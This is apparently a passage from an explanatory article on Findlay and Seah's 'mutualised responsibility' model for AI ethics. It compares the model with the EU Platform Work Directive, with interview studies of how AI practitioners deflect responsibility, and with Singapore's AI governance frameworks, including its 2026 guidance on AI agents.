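In a related paper, *Platform Workers, Data Dominion and Challenges to Work-life Quality*, Choo and Findlay set out to describe how gig workers viewed regulation, using published accounts of their experiences. They concluded that workers knew too little about the marketing of their data to be expected to say in detail what regulation they needed. This is a problem for a model in which those workers must negotiate data guidelines. Choo and Findlay acknowledge that many of their proposals are "declaratory" and need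 more empirical modelling.

### What platform workers can now demand

European law now gives platform workers much of the information that Findlay and Seah wanted them to have. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to bring the necessary national laws into force by 2 December 2026. Its main data rules cover self-employed riders as well as employees.

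Under these rules, a platform must tell riders in writing what kinds of data it monitors, why, and who receives the data. It must do this by their first working day, before changes that affect their work, and whenever they ask. It must also disclose the main factors in its automated decisions and their relative importance. Riders can take their ratings and other work data elsewhere, using free tools that the platform provides.

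Riders are also entitled to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. Most can request a review and must receive a reply within two weeks, though the directive excludes some who count as business users under another EU law. Only a human may suspend or close a rider's account. Findlay and Seah, by contrast, did not envisage formal explanations of algorithms in their model.

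Platforms must give riders' representatives, on request, the average income and weekly hours of regular workers to help with judging pay. These figures are close to the aggregated data in Findlay and Seah's early definition of looping. However, platforms report them by country, so they may be of little use to a rider who wants to judge pay in one city.

The European Union also prohibits some practices outright. A platform may not use automated systems to collect people's personal data when they are not working or offering to work. This rule would settle the invented rider's complaint without a negotiation. Platforms also may not process data about workers' private conversations or use data to predict whether workers will exercise their right to bargain collectively. Dubal still considers the directive too reliant on transparency.

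Several provisions strengthen workers' ability to bargain. Platforms must provide private channels through which workers can contact one another and their representatives. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable costs for an expert to help the workers' representatives assess a new automated system. This expert provision applies only to workers with employment status.

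Under the directive, data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit, which is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The directive does not create a licence or require platforms to agree their data rules with workers in advance. As Dubal explains, it builds on rights in the GDPR, which predates *Data Imperialism*, so the directive's resemblance to Findlay and Seah's model is not evidence that they influenced it.

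Malaysia's Gig Workers Act requires human review of certain automated decisions, but according to the think tank ISIS Malaysia, it does not establish a comprehensive system of transparency and data protection for algorithmic management. Singapore's Platform Workers Act, which took effect in January 2025, mainly covers retirement savings, compensation for work injuries and representation. It allows associations to negotiate on behalf of platform workers. Such an association could speak for the riders in Findlay and Seah's model if it took up the issue of how their data is used.

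## Reception, later studies and Singapore's policy since 2020

Findlay and Seah's ecosystem paper has attracted little public discussion. There is no known replication of the pilot or sustained criticism of mutualised responsibility, although a full search of citation indexes might find either. Other researchers' interviews with AI practitioners are therefore the best available check on what Findlay and Seah heard in Singapore.

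### One citation and two similar ideas

Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, lists the conference paper among 126 references. The article compares AI ethics with the older field of computer ethics and proposes that an ethics of digital ecosystems should succeed both, because ethical problems arise in whole systems of people and technology. Stahl describes the ecosystem metaphor as already common in writing about digital technology, so he seems to cite the paper only in passing.

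In *Responsible innovation ecosystems* (2021), which does not cite Findlay and Seah, Stahl traces the ecosystem metaphor to a 1993 business article by James Moore. The members of such an ecosystem are mostly organisations that compete, cooperate and evolve together, often around one leading company or platform. Stahl found 1,258 publications on innovation ecosystems in the Scopus database, only nine of which also matched a search for "ethic". As a remedy, Stahl proposes responsible research and innovation, which aims to make both the process and the results of innovation acceptable, desirable and sustainable.

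Shared use of the word "ecosystem" is poor evidence of influence, because writers use it differently. Stahl uses it to ask how to steer an industry, and points out that a society can choose which ecosystems to support and which to let die. Findlay and Seah use it to ask what the people involved in a decision owe one another. RVO (2026), the Dutch government's enterprise agency, uses "AI ecosystem" to mean Singapore's national research and industry.

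Jessica Morley and colleagues come closer to the 2020 proposal in *Ethics as a service* (2021). They take their model from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each manage part of a system. An independent board and the company would similarly divide the work of ethics, each with its own duties. Practitioners would choose suitable tools for each project, and outsiders would check and judge the process, whereas Findlay and Seah refuse to name an arbiter. Both papers cite an Australian interview study, Orr and Davis's *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), so some of the similarity may come from shared reading.

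### What practitioners said elsewhere

Findlay and Seah took the phrase "webs of deflection" from Orr and Davis's Australian study, and their conference paper closely follows the study's wording on algorithmic authorship and technical transparency. They cite the study as related work at the end of that part of their argument. The pilot began before the study appeared, but the two are not fully independent, because researchers who have read about deflection are more likely to notice it.

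Three later studies widen the comparison. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Widder and Nafus spoke to people at different points in the AI supply chain. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. Unlike the pilot, all four studies report their samples.

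| Study | Interviews | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Orr and Davis | 21, published January 2020 | Practitioners in Australia, with seven each from companies, the public sector and universities |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 21, February to April 2021 | CSIRO scientists and engineers, more than half of them team or group leaders |
| Widder and Nafus | 27, published September 2022 | Engineers, researchers and project managers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents |
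| Do-Ngoc and Carmel | 14, October 2025 to February 2026 | Technology developers, researchers, police, civil society and commercial staff |

None of the samples is representative. The first three studies are now history, since they describe working life before ChatGPT.

Orr and Davis found that practitioners passed responsibility back to the lawmakers, employers and clients who had set a project's limits, and on to the users and the machine itself. One said, "The clients are in charge, they retain us." Another called their employer highly ethical but could not remember what its motto stood for, which supports Findlay and Seah's doubts about codes.

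The Australian practitioners kept some responsibility themselves because their clients could not follow the technical choices. No senior manager sees the decision-sites where such choices are made. One practitioner, for example, described settling for a small improvement because there was only an afternoon to spare.

The participants' reliance on law gives less support to the case for conversation. They asked first whether something was legal, and one found the ethical question "nebulous". Another explained that regulation lets a chief executive adopt a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders. This is consistent with the pilot, where one participant's data team had a say in client data because the team was legally liable.

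Sanderson and colleagues give reason to doubt that fairness is the natural starting point. They showed each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles and began with the three or four most relevant to that person's work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, privacy and security in 17, and fairness in only ten. However, CSIRO's work includes genomics and environmental research, where a system may not sort people at all, so fairness might rank higher among developers of hiring or lending tools.

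The CSIRO interviewees also had no consensus on who is accountable for decisions based on a system's recommendations, which resembles the confusion in the pilot. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that teams identify the points where work changes hands, because they can lose track of responsibility there. They also want the project team, clients and other stakeholders to discuss at the start what fairness means. This supports Findlay and Seah's method, but Sanderson and colleagues add that an algorithm cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, so someone still has to choose between them.

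### Responsibility along the supply chain

Findlay and Seah expected shared fairness to spread from one decision-site to the next, but Widder and Nafus found that people at every stage could assign responsibility to someone else. One participant who made general-purpose tools compared the work to selling pipe-making equipment that a customer then used to make gun barrels. Another, an engineer who had assembled a translation demonstration from open-source parts, disclaimed full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed a service.

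A technical lead at a virtual-reality company was much closer to the customers, who included defence companies. He was relieved that programme managers dealt with them, and he worried about depending on Facebook's hardware.

Widder and Nafus connect this pattern to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that each team can work on its own part without knowing the details of the others. Modularity helps people build large systems, but it also makes ignorance of the rest of the chain seem like good engineering. A conversation within one team can do little about that if the other teams are absent.

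Some engineers did take responsibility when they could picture the people affected. Members of a team building a body scanner scanned one another and discussed their reactions, which were often intensely personal. On another project, an engineer inspected videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she feared it would be used to monitor the workers' breaks. Her team gave the work low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus call this a soft form of resistance. It suggests that even well-placed developers may not expect an open objection to succeed.

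Widder and Nafus recommend "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Developers would start from their working relationships instead of trying to foresee every use of their code. This is compatible with mutualised responsibility and gives it a more workable limit, since a developer can reasonably answer to the teams before and after them in the chain.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel show that deflection persists even among people with a strong moral purpose. One technology developer said ethical questions always fall to the "applicator" of a technology, because its creator cannot know how others will apply it. An investigator described several layers of checking, then left the final judgement to the courts. Both had recognised the concern, so greater awareness alone would have changed little.

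Their participants also disagreed about what fighting trafficking required. The same investigator would use personal data about exploitation "regardless of any repercussions". Another participant who worked with law enforcement thought that identifying individuals made a system much riskier, and accepted weaker detection to protect human rights. The two could agree that trafficking is wrong and still want different software. This is a serious problem for the claim in Findlay and Seah's working paper that people can recognise fairness without defining it.

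The study also contains the best evidence that deliberation can change a product. One team was building a screening tool for workers, and frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so they could tell apart people with similar names. The developers weighed the benefit against the risk to workers and left the photographs out. Another organisation designed its support chatbot for users whose abusers might be watching, so it has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses and includes a quick-exit button.

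These teams had the authority to act on their conclusions. A participant building a tool to assess forced-labour risk wanted to work with its intended users, but the fellowship supporting the project provided no resources, connections or mandate for this. The participant lost motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished.

The interviews suggest that developers will accept responsibility for their own technical choices, and sometimes for people they can imagine clearly, but are much less willing to accept it for what happens after they hand over their work. Findlay and Seah were right that responsibility is deflected, but too hopeful about how easily it would pass from one group to another.

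### From Singapore's model framework to AI agents

Singapore's data protection agency, the Personal Data Protection Commission, published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. The framework advises companies on internal governance, human oversight, operations and communication with the public. With the second edition, the agency issued a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples.

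Findlay and Seah thought the framework was of little use to engineers. They reported "moderate understanding and reserved uptake" among developers in their early conversations. Their criticism is only partly fair, because the framework's advice on operations covers data quality, bias and model testing, which are engineers' work. But the framework gives engineers no right to insist that their employers follow it.

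Singapore has since produced much more that engineers can use directly, as the table shows.

| Measure | What practitioners get | What users and data subjects get | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework (2019, 2020) | Advice on data and models, through their employer | Encouragement for companies to explain their use of AI and accept feedback | No |
| AI Verify (2022) | Software tests and a list of process checks | Test reports, if a company shares them | No |
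| Guidelines on personal data in AI systems (2024) | An explanation of data protection duties in development and use | An explanation of how consent and notification apply | The guidelines are not, but the data protection law they explain is |
| Model framework for generative AI (2024) | Advice on data, testing, security and incident reporting | Proposals for labelling AI-generated content and for redress after harm | No |
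| Project Moonshot (2024) | Tests for applications built on language models | No direct role | No |
| Model framework for agentic AI (2026) | Advice on limiting, testing and monitoring agents | Information and training for users | No |

AI Verify addresses much of the complaint about engineers. In the invented supermarket project, it could help the developer measure the gap between younger and older applicants' chances of being shortlisted. AI Verify does not set an ethical standard, so the team would still have to decide whether the gap was unfair. The software would complement the conversation well by giving the analysts and store managers definite figures to discuss.

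The generative AI framework also proposes allocating responsibility along the supply chain according to how much control each party has, an idea it takes from cloud computing, as Morley and colleagues did. Developers would know their share before work began, which would make it harder for them to deflect responsibility. But the maker of a general-purpose model could argue that they have little control over its uses and should bear little responsibility. Findlay and Seah's joint duty would be stricter but harder to enforce.

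In January 2026, Singapore issued its framework for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data in advance and to decide which actions need human approval. The meeting where a team makes these choices may be the most important decision-site.

None of these measures gives data subjects a formal role in design decisions. For narrower problems, Singapore has used binding laws, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, but it has kept its general AI frameworks voluntary.

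### Where Seah and Findlay went next

On 12 December 2020, less than three months after the AI for Good conference, Seah presented *Nose to Glass* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, according to CAIDG. She argued in the paper that few organisations were using the available tools for responsible AI. She recommended a different research method, with researchers doing more ethnography to observe how people work inside those organisations.

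The pilot, like all four interview studies, depends on what people say about their work. Ethnography would address this weakness. An observer might have seen how the pilot participant's colleagues decided to carry on after the data-transfer breach, and who had the power to stop them. Getting permission would be difficult, since staff had already refused to discuss company documents because of non-disclosure agreements.

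In 2021, Findlay looked beyond practitioners and called for communities to help set AI's priorities, which would bring in people the pilot had left out. His later "ethics plus" would add legal force, which Singapore's general AI frameworks still lack.
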